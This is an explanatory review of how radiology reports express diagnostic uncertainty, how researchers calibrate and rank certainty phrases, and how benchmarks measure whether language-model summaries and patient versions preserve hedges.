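In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), MIT researchers who suggest better certainty phrases to radiologists, argue that a person who says "high confidence" usually has a range in mind, perhaps 80 to 100 percent, and that this range varies from person to person. They therefore represent each phrase as a probability distribution, a curve showing how much weight each value between 0 and 100 percent gets.

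They use beta distributions, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, α and β. The height of the curve at probability p is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

and its average is α ÷ (α + β). When the two parameters are equal, the curve is symmetrical around 50 percent, and larger values make it narrower. This allows a distinction that a single number can't make. "Exactly equal probability" and "maybe" might both average 50 percent, but the first needs a narrow spike and the second a broad hump. As simple examples, a conference poster by Wang and colleagues gives Beta(2, 2) for "maybe", which averages 50 percent, and Beta(4, 1) for "likely", which averages 80 percent and leans towards certainty.

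For radiology, the researchers fitted the curves to the survey in which 142 radiologists picked a preferred phrase for each level of certainty. They chose α and β so that each curve had the same average and spread as the survey answers. The curve for "consistent with" climbs steeply towards 100 percent, while the one for "may represent" is a wide bell around 50 percent.

The figures for "possibly" are an example of the data behind such a curve. Of the radiologists, 4.9 percent (7 people) linked the phrase to a probability of 0 to 5 percent, 17.6 percent (25) to 10 to 25 percent, 16.9 percent (24) to 25 to 75 percent, and 0.7 percent (1) to 75 to 90 percent. These shares total only about 40 percent, apparently because most of the radiologists never picked "possibly" for any level. If we put each of the 57 choices at the middle of its range, they average about 30 percent, with a standard deviation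 of about 19 points. The beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation is roughly Beta(1.4, 3.2).

That is well below the 50 percent that the New York lexicon assigns to "possible". Part of the difference may come from reading the survey in reverse. The radiologists started with a level of certainty and chose a phrase, but a reader has to infer the level from the phrase, which depends on how often each level comes up. If radiologists are in doubt far more often than they are 97 percent sure that a disease is absent, then "possibly" in a report usually means a higher probability than the survey suggests.

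### Measuring calibration

With a probability for each phrase, researchers can compare what radiologists wrote with what patients had. Let S be the stated probability of a disease, and let Y be 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A radiologist is perfectly calibrated if

E[Y | S] = S

where E means "average", so that a stated 30 percent comes true 30 percent of the time. The expected calibration error is the average size of the departure from this ideal:

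ECE = E[ |E[Y | S] − S| ]

To estimate it, researchers sort the cases into bands of similar stated probability and compute

ECE ≈ Σ pₘ × |rₘ − gₘ|

Here pₘ is the share of all cases in band m, rₘ is the share of those cases in which the disease was present, and gₘ is their average stated probability.

Suppose a radiologist writes "likely" about ten patients and "possible" about ten others, and that we read "likely" as 75 percent and "possible" as 50. The disease turns out to be present in six of the "likely" cases and four of the "possible" ones. Each phrase accounts for half the cases, so the error is

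0.5 × |0.60 − 0.75| + 0.5 × |0.40 − 0.50| = 0.075 + 0.050 = 0.125

On average, the stated probabilities are 12.5 percentage points away from the observed frequencies. The radiologist is overconfident with both phrases, but you can't tell that from the average error alone. If six of the "possible" cases had been true instead of four, the radiologist would have been underconfident with that phrase and the average error would have been the same. With only ten cases per phrase, the errors could also be due to chance. A radiologist whose "likely" meant 75 percent would be right in six or fewer of ten cases about 22 percent of the time.

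Wang and colleagues adapt this calculation to phrases that are curves. A "likely" case no longer belongs to one band. Instead they divide it among all the bands, in proportion to how much of the curve lies in each. If wₙₘ is the share of case n that goes to band m, and N is the number of cases, then

rₘ = Σₙ wₙₘ yₙ ÷ Σₙ wₙₘ and pₘ = Σₙ wₙₘ ÷ N

The researchers averaged the stated probability within each band in the same weighted way, then added up the gaps as before. With only two bands, below and above 50 percent, a "maybe" with the curve Beta(2, 2) counts half in each. A "likely" with the curve Beta(4, 1) counts 6 percent in the lower band and 94 percent in the upper one. The researchers used 100 bands. With single numbers, changing the number of bands can change the shape of a calibration plot. Dividing each case among the bands largely removes that problem.

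### How well calibrated radiologists are

To test real reports, the team used CT scans as the source of truth because they show the chest in three dimensions and in more detail than X-rays. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from January to September 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The two scans in each pair were taken at most 12 hours apart, so the patient's condition had little time to change. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, extracted each disease and the certainty phrase attached to it.

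Radiologists tended to be overconfident when they used strong phrases such as "likely" and underconfident when they used weak ones such as "possibly", meaning that the disease was present more often than the weak phrases implied. Both tendencies made the implied probabilities too extreme. A radiologist who implies a 10 percent chance of a disease that is present 25 percent of the time is underconfident in this sense, but too sure that the disease is absent.

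However, the method can produce some of this pattern. If a radiologist writes "possible" about every patient and the disease is present in exactly half of them, reading "possible" as 50 percent gives a calibration error of zero. If the curve Beta(2, 2) replaces that number, the method divides every case among the bands in the same way, so the disease appears in 50 percent of the cases in every band. The radiologist then looks underconfident in the band near 20 percent and overconfident in the band near 80 percent, and the error rises to about 0.19. Using several phrases weakens this effect but does not remove it. It would help to see the average of each phrase's curve next to the percentage of cases in which the disease was present.

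The smoothing explains less about the differences between diseases, because each phrase had the same curve for every disease. Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis, a common partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about less clear-cut conditions such as infection. A general rule that radiologists overstate their confidence would therefore be wrong for some diagnoses.

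Individual radiologists also differed. One, whom the paper calls Bo, often wrote "may", while another, Christen, often wrote "likely". A third, Avinash, had a calibration curve much like Bo's but was less well calibrated overall. This can happen because overall calibration error also depends on how often radiologists use the phrases they calibrate worst.

The CT reports are an imperfect answer key. Radiologists hedge in them too, and the researchers counted each hedged finding as a fraction, equal to the share of the phrase's curve that lies above 50 percent. If a CT report called a pneumonia "likely" and the curve for "likely" were Beta(4, 1), the finding would count as 94 percent of a pneumonia. The language model also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample of about 150 reports, it was right on 97 percent of the items in X-ray reports and 91 percent of those in CT reports. Its accuracy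 on new reports may be lower, because the researchers used the same sample to improve its instructions. Patients who have a CT scan within hours of an X-ray are also unusual. Many probably had the scan because they were very ill or because the X-ray left a question open.

Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues made a looser check in their Bangkok study of appendicitis. The disease was more common at each higher level of stated certainty, whether they sorted the CT reports by the original wording, the second reading or the lexicon. This suggests that radiologists' phrases are in the right order, but they could still be poorly calibrated, because all of them could be too strong.

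### Advice to swap phrases

A statistician can correct a forecaster's numbers directly, for instance by changing every 80 percent to 70. Phrases can't be adjusted this way. If "maybe" is represented by the distribution Beta(2, 2), nobody knows which English word would represent Beta(2, 2.2). Wang and colleagues therefore recommend replacing one existing phrase with another.

For every pair of phrases, they calculate how much the calibration error would change if radiologists replaced the first with the second. They then look for the combination of swaps that most reduces the error, with a penalty for large changes in how often each phrase appears. This is an optimal transport problem. The result is a table of advice for each disease. The advice might be to change 30 percent of a radiologist's uses of "likely" to "maybe".

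The paper recommends replacing "present" and "likely" with "may" for oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, because radiologists were overconfident about it. For atelectasis, the paper contradicts itself: the main text recommends replacing "absent" with "may", but a figure caption recommends replacing "present" with "may". The main text is probably right, because radiologists were underconfident about atelectasis. Replacing "absent" with "may" raises the stated probability, whereas replacing "present" would lower it further.

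The swaps reduced the error on reports that the researchers had set aside for testing. But the researchers made those swaps by calculation, and MIT News reports that they still want to study whether radiologists would accept such advice and could follow it. Following it might be hard, because a radiologist told to weaken 30 percent of their "likely" diagnoses would still have to decide which ones, and the calculation doesn't identify them.

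Calibration is also a poor goal on its own. In the invented example, ten of the 20 patients had the disease. If the radiologist had written "possible" about all 20, the stated probability of 50 percent would have matched the outcome, and the calibration error would have fallen from 0.125 to zero. But the reports would have been useless for telling which patients had the disease. The researchers warn against turning every "present" into "maybe". New wording also cannot help a radiologist see more in the image. If a radiologist often misses atelectasis, only better detection will make their "absent" more trustworthy.

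### Ranking phrases by comparison

In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) have language models compare the certainty expressed in whole sentences, two at a time. They consider experts' ratings of isolated phrases too inconsistent to rely on. They also want to account for the rest of the sentence, since "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" may not express the same certainty.

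The researchers used 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which human annotators had marked findings as definite or tentative. They kept 2,066 tentative findings, each paired with its sentence. A model extracted the words that made each finding tentative, and the researchers kept the 42 phrases that occurred at least ten times. The most common was "or", as in "pneumonia or atelectasis", with 373 uses, followed by "likely" with 239 and "may" with 215. They dropped "difficult to assess" because it describes what the image could show rather than how probable the finding is.

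The 42 phrases make 861 possible pairs. For each pair of phrases, the researchers drew ten pairs of example sentences and asked four models which sentence in each pair expressed more certainty that the finding was present. They replaced the name of the finding with a placeholder so that the models could not choose the sentence that named the more common disease. Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude and the medical model MedGemma each made all 8,610 comparisons.

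To turn the results into a ranking, the researchers used TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games. Each phrase is a player, each comparison is a match, and the phrase that sounds more certain wins. Every phrase starts with a score of 25. A win raises the score and a loss lowers it, and an unexpected result changes it more than an expected one. TrueSkill also tracks how certain each score is, so later matches usually change it less. Because the order of the matches affects the scores, the researchers ran them in ten random orders and averaged the results. "Less likely" scored lowest, at 7.07, and "most likely" scored highest, at 43.44.

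These scores are not yet probabilities. For that, two radiologists read ten sentences with "less likely" and ten with "most likely" and estimated how probable the finding was in each. Their averages were 17.0 and 83.9 percent. The researchers then drew an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, through those two points:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.089 × (μ − 24.89)))

In this formula μ is the TrueSkill score. A score of 24.89 gives 50 percent, and a score of 35 gives about 71 percent.

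The system scores a new sentence in much the same way, comparing it with phrases of similar strength until its position settles. This took about 25 rounds on average and cost 4.5 cents per sentence. The probabilities for tentative findings averaged 46 percent and ranged from 10 to 89 percent. For pneumonia alone, they ranged from 10 to 87 percent. Older software that sorts findings into "positive", "negative" and "uncertain" would put all of those pneumonia findings in one group.

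To check the ranking, six physicians (two radiologists, two general practitioners, an internist and an oncologist) each judged 50 pairs of phrases. Their choices matched the ranking in 78 percent of cases on average, from 66 percent for one general practitioner to 86 percent for the internist. Guessing would have produced 50 percent. The result supports the broad order of the phrases, but it is weaker evidence about close neighbours, because pairs picked at random include some easy ones, such as a phrase near the top against one near the bottom. Each physician also judged only 50 of the 861 possible pairs.

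### Comparing the two routes

Wang and colleagues' method depends on a survey that included no patient cases, so "likely" has the same curve whether it comes before "pneumonia" or "cancer", and whether or not the rest of the sentence weakens it. A beta curve is also too simple for words like "possible", which people seem to understand as either near zero or near 50 percent, because it can't peak in both places. However, the curves keep some of the disagreement between radiologists, and the CT reports provide an outside test of the wording.

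Rabaey and colleagues read each phrase in its sentence but reduce it to a single probability, which loses the differences between readers. TrueSkill's measure of uncertainty doesn't restore them, since it describes how settled the ranking is. The study also has no scans or final diagnoses to check the probabilities against.

Moreover, its ranking comes from models. When the researchers repeated the ranking with half as many comparisons, they got almost the same order, but this shows only that the models are consistent. The four models agreed with one another on about 86 percent of comparisons, somewhat more than the doctors agreed with the ranking. The two figures come from different tasks, so the gap may not be meaningful. Still, models trained on similar text could easily make the same mistake, and adding a fifth might not expose it.

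Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions. As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but their numbers were generally higher, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance". The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at 37. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which builds a table of 115 expressions from human ratings, also finds that models attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do.

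This favours having models rank the phrases and radiologists supply the numbers, as Rabaey and colleagues did. But their study had only two radiologists, who supplied only two numbers. Everything between 17 and 84 percent depends on the distances between TrueSkill scores, which don't measure differences in probability. If every judge ranks "very likely" above "likely", the two phrases can get very different scores even if people think they differ by only five percentage points. Having more radiologists judge additional anchor phrases in the middle of the scale would show how much this matters.

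### When a changed phrase changes treatment

A shift of 25 percentage points sounds serious, but whether it affects the patient depends on what the doctor would do at each probability. A standard way to think about this is the threshold model, which *The threshold model revisited* traces to Pauker and Kassirer. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't. At a probability p, treatment is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which happens when

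p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. It is 20 percent if the benefit is four times the harm, and 90 percent if the harm is nine times the benefit. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy, which is highly toxic.

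Suppose that a model changes "possible" to "likely" and that the two words mean 50 and 80 percent. If a doctor treats only above a threshold of 60 percent, the patient receives a treatment that the original wording would not have justified. The rewording doesn't affect the decision if the threshold is 20 percent, when the doctor treats in both cases, or 90 percent, when the doctor treats in neither. A much smaller shift, from 58 to 62 percent, would change the decision at the 60 percent threshold.

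Assigning each phrase a single probability is too simple, because doctors don't all read a phrase the same way. Suppose their readings of "possible" follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution and their readings of "likely" follow a Beta(4, 1) distribution. For each phrase, the share of doctors who would treat is then the area under the curve to the right of the threshold.

| Treatment threshold | Doctors who treat after "possible" | Doctors who treat after "likely" |
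|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 35% | 87% |
| 90% | 3% | 34% |

The change of phrase still matters most at the middle threshold. But at the 90 percent threshold, where the single numbers implied no effect, about a third of the doctors would treat based on the rewritten phrase. At 60 percent, a third would already treat based on the original.

Doctors can also order a test instead of treating or doing nothing. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a second, lower threshold, below which the disease is too improbable to be worth testing for. If that threshold is 15 percent, a rewrite that changes "possible" to "unlikely" could lead a doctor not to order a follow-up scan.

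The X-ray report is only part of what the doctor knows. A doctor who has already found a high fever and heard crackling in the patient's lungs may think pneumonia is 70 percent likely before opening the report, and might prescribe antibiotics whether the wording is "possible" or "likely". The wording will probably matter more to a doctor who has no strong opinion and ordered the X-ray to help form one.

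## How to measure whether a rewrite kept the uncertainty

In an ideal study, a radiologist would sign a report and then privately write down how probable each diagnosis was. The numbers should come after signing because thinking in percentages might change the wording. A model would then rewrite the report. One group of readers would see the original, another would see the rewrite, and both would estimate the probability of each diagnosis. The groups have to be separate because someone who has just read "possible" may still have it in mind when the rewrite says "probable".

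Let a be the author's probability, r₁ the average estimate from readers of the original, and r₂ the average estimate from readers of the rewrite. The total error then splits into two parts:

r₂ − a = (r₁ − a) + (r₂ − r₁)

The first bracket is the error readers would have made with the original wording, and the second is the error the rewrite added. Suppose a radiologist writes "appendicitis cannot be excluded" and means 20 percent. Readers of that phrase estimate 35 percent on average, and readers of a rewrite that says "possible appendicitis" estimate 50 percent. The total error is 30 percentage points, and the rewrite added 15 of them.

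The two parts can have opposite signs, as when a model strengthens an overcautious radiologist's "possible" to "probable". Suppose the radiologist thinks the probability is 70 percent, and readers estimate 45 percent from the original and 75 percent from the rewrite. The rewrite raises readers' estimate by 30 points but shrinks the error from 25 points to 5. Researchers who measured only the total error would miss the 30-point change.

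Testing a plain-language version requires one more group of readers. If doctors read the original and patients read the rewrite, any difference between their interpretations could come from the new text or the new audience. Having another group of patients read the original would separate these two effects.

No study of rewriting seems to have recorded how probable writers thought their claims were. Most researchers work from archives, so they cannot ask a radiologist what "possible" meant in an old report. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) came closest. In its main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals and rated their own agreement and confidence from 0 to 100. A model produced another paragraph from each writer's rating, notes or full text, and the writer could edit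 it. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved. The AI-assisted paragraphs made the writers seem 7.8 points more confident than the paragraphs they wrote themselves.

That figure is the second bracket, one set of readers' ratings minus another's. The writers' own ratings could in principle supply the first bracket too, but they measure confidence in a political opinion, not the probability of a factual claim. A person can be completely sure that vaccination should be compulsory, and no later test will show whether they were right. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, also gave people either an original text or a version that a model had relayed 100 times, but had no author's probability to compare with the readers' impressions.

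### Comparing two texts side by side

Most researchers leave out both the author and the reader, and ask only whether the wording sounds as certain as before. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give this question a formal definition. If c(x) is the expressed certainty of a text x, from 0 to 1, the change between a source x₁ and its rewrite x₂ is

δ = c(x₂) − c(x₁)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds surer than the original (inflation), and a negative δ means it sounds less sure (deflation). The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. If a model rewrites 100 sentences and 25 sound surer, 15 less sure and 60 the same, the upward rate is 25 percent, the downward rate is 15 percent, and the distortion rate is their sum, 40 percent. The rate counts every change, whereas upward and downward changes would partly cancel in an average of δ.

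The researchers cannot measure c directly from a text, so they estimate the sign of δ by asking a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, whether the source or the rewrite sounds more certain. The judge sees the two texts as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which. It first reasons about the signs of certainty in each text, then picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B".

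Model judges can favour a text because of its position, so the researchers run every comparison twice, with the order reversed. They keep the weaker verdict if both runs favour the same text by different amounts, and count the pair as a tie if the runs conflict. In their scientific tests, the runs conflicted for 7 to 18 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the task. A stronger model reviewed the conflicting pairs and classified half as ties and about 15 percent as real changes, but could not settle a third. Counting all the conflicting pairs as ties probably hides only a few real changes in every hundred pairs.

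### Why scoring each text separately fails

Earlier work mostly scored one text at a time. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (2025) compared five ways to score a text, from counting matches to a list of 540 hedges to asking GPT-4, and adopted the one that best matched human annotations. Taking the difference between the original's score and the rewrite's seems like an easy way to get δ.

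Belem and colleagues had two models edit each of 400 scientific findings to sound more certain or less certain, usually by changing a few words. They then scored the originals and the edited versions from −1 to 1 with a classifier, a small language model trained on human ratings of certainty. The score typically fell by 1.03 when the edit weakened the finding, but typically rose by only 0.04 when the edit strengthened it.

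The classifier's scores were already so close to the maximum that they could barely rise. A related classifier gave a certainty of 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested the importance" of liver disease in a muscle disorder, and 0.999 when "suggested" became "strongly support", though a human reader would notice the difference at once. Asking a language model to rate each text from 0 to 1 failed in much the same way. With no other text for comparison, the model often gave identical scores to sentences that differed only by a word such as "strongly" or "potentially".

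### Does the judge agree with people?

To check the judge, Belem and colleagues showed 240 pairs of texts to people recruited online. Each person compared 20 pairs on the same five-point scale. After the researchers excluded nine people for inattention, 129 remained, giving about 11 judgements per pair.

The people had passed a screening test that required them to choose the majority answer in at least four of five examples, but they still agreed poorly. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, close to the 0.217 for radiologists choosing phrases. Unscreened readers might agree even less.

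The researchers then compared each person's answers with the average of everyone else's. They used Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two sets of answers rank the pairs in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. People scored 0.34 on average, and the model judge scored 0.47, so the judge is a better guide to the typical reader than a randomly chosen person. That is easy to achieve when people disagree this much, but the judge also scored higher than the best of the older classifiers.

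The distortion rate depends most on where the judge draws the line between "no clear difference" and "slightly", and correlation does not test this. If a judge shifted every verdict one step towards calling the rewrite more confident, its ranking of the pairs would hardly change, so its correlation with people's verdicts would stay about the same, but every tie would count as inflation.

The annotators also saw only scientific findings, but Belem and colleagues use the same judge on sentences from radiology reports. A phrase like "top normal in size" may mean something different to a radiologist than to the general public, and no radiologists checked the judge's output on those sentences.

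### False alarms and missed changes

A judge that reports changes where there were none will raise the measured distortion rate of every model it assesses. While developing their method, Belem and colleagues tested an earlier version of the judge on 100 pairs whose certainty they had deliberately changed and 100 whose certainty they had kept the same. That version could answer only "Text A", "Text B" or "Tie".

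| Pair | Judged surer | Judged less sure | Tie | Conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same certainty | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |
| Weakened | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Strengthened | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The judge caught 95 percent of the real changes, but it also reported a change in 13 of the 100 pairs that were meant to be the same. We can estimate how much this matters. If t is the true share of changed pairs, the judge will report

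0.95 × t + 0.13 × (1 − t)

A reported rate of 30 percent would then correspond to a true rate of about 21 percent, while a reported rate of 75 percent would barely change. False alarms therefore matter most for the models and tasks that seem to do best.

The false alarms were also uneven, with nine for inflation and four for deflation. Belem and colleagues report that most models inflate certainty about one and a half to two times as often as they deflate it, and a judge biased towards inflation could produce some of that imbalance by itself. But with only 13 false alarms, the uneven split may be chance. An unbiased judge would label nine or more of them as inflation about 13 percent of the time.

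There are reasons not to apply this correction mechanically. Models wrote the "same certainty" paraphrases, and some may really have changed the certainty. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of the pairs and agreed much less about these than about the others. The final judge has different instructions and more possible answers, which could raise or lower its error rate. It later marked only 11 percent of one model's radiology paraphrases as changed, so its false alarm rate on those sentences cannot have been 13 percent.

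The choice of threshold has a larger effect. When models rewrote scientific findings as news, the distortion rate ranged from 44 to 75 percent, but it fell to between 4 and 16 percent when only changes the judge rated as clear were counted. Most of the changes were therefore slight, and readers might well disagree about whether the two sentences differ. The rate also depends on the instrument. For Claude Haiku 4.5's paraphrases of radiology sentences, it was 29 percent with the model judge and 13 percent with the best older classifier.

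Judges can also miss changes, especially when a lot of other text changes too. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered one claim in each of 80 passages. Half of the changes involved words like "may" and "will", and the rest involved frequency or precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether each altered passage kept the original meaning, both when the rest of the passage was unchanged and when one of the four models had reworded it.

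In Kaliutau's test, the judges should have rejected a changed claim whether or not the passage around it was also reworded. All of them wrongly approved it 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the passage was reworded. One judge rejected a sentence in which only "often" had been changed to "always", then approved the same sentence in a reworded passage, calling the change minor. Wrong approvals fell by 24 to 76 points after Kaliutau added a checklist for changes in possibility, frequency, scope and cause to the judges' instructions.

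A stricter judge may also reject good rewrites. Kaliutau's test could not show how often, because its only acceptable passages were originals with a heading added. Belem and colleagues' judge is probably less prone to this kind of mistake in their main tests, since it compares single sentences and the question is specifically about confidence. The risk is greater when it compares whole documents.

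### Following each diagnosis through the text

A clinical note can contain a dozen diagnoses, each with its own degree of doubt, so a single judgment of the whole note would be nearly useless. Du and colleagues instead track individual cue-target pairs. They sort the cues into five levels, from least to most uncertain: certain absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and "non-asserted", which covers conditions that someone still has to check for.

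For each pair in the source, they search the model's output for the target, meaning the medical claim. They accept the same words, a variant form, or another term that a large medical vocabulary lists under the same concept. They then calculate five rates. A note that says "possible pneumonia" could contribute to them in these ways:

| Rate | What it measures | Example in the output |
|---|---|---|
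| Target retained | Share of all source pairs whose target still appears | Any mention of pneumonia |
| Uncertainty retained | Share of retained pairs that stay at the same level | "may be pneumonia" |
| Certainty assertion | Share of retained pairs that lose the cue entirely | "pneumonia" |
| Partial certainty | Share of retained pairs that move towards certainty but keep some doubt | "probable pneumonia" |
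| Over-hedging | Share of retained pairs that move away from certainty | "unclear whether this is pneumonia" |

This is better than judging a document as a whole because it shows which diagnosis changed and in which direction, and it separates a lost hedge from a lost diagnosis. The benchmark is also large, with 9,184 pairs from 1,200 documents. The researchers extracted the pairs with fixed rules to avoid using one language model to create a test for another. Two of them, who had medical backgrounds, checked 891 of the pairs and found 82 percent correct.

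The rates themselves are less reliable, because software that relies on lists may miss a target or a hedge that the model has put into everyday language. If a patient version replaces a diagnosis with a description that isn't in the medical vocabulary, the diagnosis will count as dropped. Du and colleagues do not explain how they identified hedges in the output. If they used the same list of about 90 cues as for the source, "there is a chance of pneumonia" would count as a definite assertion, because it matches no cue on the list. Both problems would affect patient versions most, since their purpose is to replace the original vocabulary.

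The scale also mixes certainty with absence. Its most certain level is "certain absent", and it has no level for "certainly present". Changing "possible pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" therefore counts as a move towards certainty, as does changing it to "probable pneumonia", though the two changes would lead a doctor to opposite conclusions. More than a third of all the pairs (3,233) are statements of absence. If a model rewords "no evidence of pneumonia" as "the scan did not find pneumonia" and the software does not recognise the new negation, it could count a faithful sentence as a lost cue. Separate results for hedged and negated diagnoses would show how often this happened, but the published rates combine them.

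Some cues appear at more than one level of the scale. The full list has "possible" and "could be" under both the possible level and the non-asserted level. "Suspicious for" is at the probable level in the main text but at the possible level in the appendix. Software could therefore record a change of level even when the model copied the phrase exactly.

Each retained pair should either stay at its level, lose its cue, move towards certainty or move away from it, so the rates for these four outcomes should add up to 100 percent. Instead, they add up to between 83.7 and 93.1 percent, and Du and colleagues do not say what happened to the remaining pairs. The shortfall is largest for Claude Haiku 4.5's patient versions, where 33.6 percent of retained pairs kept their level. If all the unexplained pairs did too, the figure would be 49.9 percent. Either way, the model often failed to preserve the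 uncertainty, but the reported rates do not establish exactly how often.

Finally, the benchmark contains only claims that were hedged or negated in the source. If a model weakens an unhedged "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia", none of the five rates will change, so inflation is easier to find than deflation. Belem and colleagues avoid this problem by testing equal numbers of certain and uncertain sentences from radiology reports.

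### An early method for summaries

Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, tried to track uncertainty from articles into their summaries. They collected 150 articles from an education website and a self-help blog, and had GPT-4 summarise each in at most 200 words. GPT-4 then labelled each expression of uncertainty in the articles and summaries as one of five types, including possibility ("it may be raining"), belief ("he believes") and condition ("if it rains").

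For each tagged part of a summary, software found the most similar stretch of 20 to 30 words in the article. If that stretch contained only tags of the same type, the researchers counted a match. They found 426 matches among the 632 tags in the summaries, a precision of 0.67. The matched stretches of the articles contained 865 tags, which gives a recall of 0.49.

Low precision suggests that a summary contains doubt that its source did not express in the same way, while low recall suggests that the summary dropped doubt that its source expressed. But the method compares the type of uncertainty, not its strength. "May" and "probably" both express possibility, so a model could replace every "may" with "probably" and still get a perfect score. Recall also leaves out passages that the summary did not draw on. The articles contained 1,425 tags, though nobody would expect a summary a quarter as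 long to keep every one.

The tags were not very reliable either. Two linguists reviewed GPT-4's work on 15 articles and found 58.8 percent of the elements correct. GPT-4 fixed all of its errors in those articles after two rounds, but its prompt included the linguists' corrections and explanations. On two other articles, its accuracy was 80.4 percent. A precision of 0.67 could therefore reflect bad tags as well as bad summaries.

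### Why similarity scores miss the problem

Developers often check a rewrite by measuring how similar it is to the source. The simplest scores count shared words. If a model deletes "may" from "The overexpanded lungs may reflect COPD," all five remaining words appear in the original, but the sentence now states a diagnosis that the original only suggested. The paraphrase "COPD is one possible reason the lungs look too large" keeps the uncertainty but scores lower, because only three of its ten words appear in the original.

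Newer scores compare meanings instead of spellings. BERTScore, for example, uses a language model to match each word in one text with the closest word in the other, so "large" can partly match "overexpanded". Deleting one hedge barely lowers the score, because nearly every other word still has a good match. Du and colleagues found BERTScores between 82.0 and 86.5 percent for all their models, tasks and instructions, while the share of retained diagnoses that kept their level of doubt ranged from 34 to 63 percent. The two measures tended to rise together, so BERTScore partly reflects better rewriting. But a developer who saw only a score of 82 could not tell that most of the hedges had changed.

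Similarity scores based on embeddings, which represent a whole text as a list of numbers, are also poor at detecting changes in certainty. In Belem and colleagues' controlled test, the typical similarity between a finding and its edited version was close to the maximum, although the edits had deliberately changed the finding's certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details in a short news article as a model relayed it 100 times. On average, only about nine details remained, and hedges were among the first to disappear, but the similarity score fell only moderately. These scores mostly measure whether two texts are about the same thing, so "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can score as very similar.

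### What a sound measure needs

A sound measure would start from a list of the source's claims, including unhedged ones, and find each in the rewrite. Belem and colleagues do something close to this for whole documents. Their judge identifies the claims or sentences that two texts share and compares the certainty of each. They tested the medical version on 160 pairs with known changes, but they also used those pairs to improve the instructions, so the method still needs an independent check against human judgement.

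The calculation has to include the claims a rewrite drops. Suppose a report contains 100 hedged diagnoses. One model keeps 90 of them, 60 with the original degree of doubt. Another keeps only 30, but 27 of those have the original degree of doubt. The second model scores much higher if only the retained diagnoses count, at 90 percent against 67. But it preserved the doubt in only 27 of the 100 original diagnoses, compared with 60 for the first model.

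The results should also include the direction and size of each change. A model that changes "may" to "might" in 40 of 100 sentences has the same distortion rate as one that turns suspected diagnoses into confirmed ones in 40 of 100. The five-point scale gives a rough idea of size. A better estimate would come from asking the kind of people who will read the text what probability each phrase conveys to them.

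Researchers also need to know how much readers' estimates differ when the text is unchanged, which they could measure by giving the same original to two separate groups. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 25 people, the group averages will often differ by 5 or 6 points by chance, and occasionally by more than 11. An 8-point shift after rewriting a single report would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance, but a consistent 8-point shift across several hundred reports would be easy to detect.

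## Clinical summaries, report impressions and patient versions

Du and colleagues asked three models to rewrite the 1,200 clinical documents in their benchmark as brief handoff summaries for the next clinician and as plain-language versions for the patient. The patient versions were supposed to have a calm and supportive tone and keep the meaning unchanged. The documents were sections of hospital discharge notes, the findings and impressions of radiology reports, and full pathology reports, which describe tissue samples. They averaged 572 words.

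The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The basic instructions did not mention hedges. The researchers then searched the output for each of the benchmark's 9,184 cue-target pairs.

| Rewrite | Claims still present | Same level of doubt (of those present) | Cue gone (of those present) | Intact (of all source claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
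| Summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.3% | 43.3% | 41.9% | 23.9% |
| Summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% | 22.8% |
| Summary, gpt-oss-120b | 53.4% | 44.4% | 37.9% | 23.7% |
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% | 33.6% | 45.0% | 11.0% |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.5% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 18.1% |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 48.1% | 37.8% | 42.8% | 18.2% |

The last column multiplies the first two. Gemini's summaries mentioned half of the source claims and kept the original level of doubt for 45.6 percent of those, or about 23 percent of all source claims. The figure for Claude Haiku's patient versions was 11 percent. These products are approximate if the researchers averaged their rates over documents. They would rise to between 16 and 29 percent if every pair that the published rates don't account for had kept its level of doubt.

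Models made only 1.3 to 2.2 percent of the retained claims less certain. They made another 4 to 6 percent more certain while keeping some hedge. In most of the changes the software detected, the uncertainty cue had disappeared.

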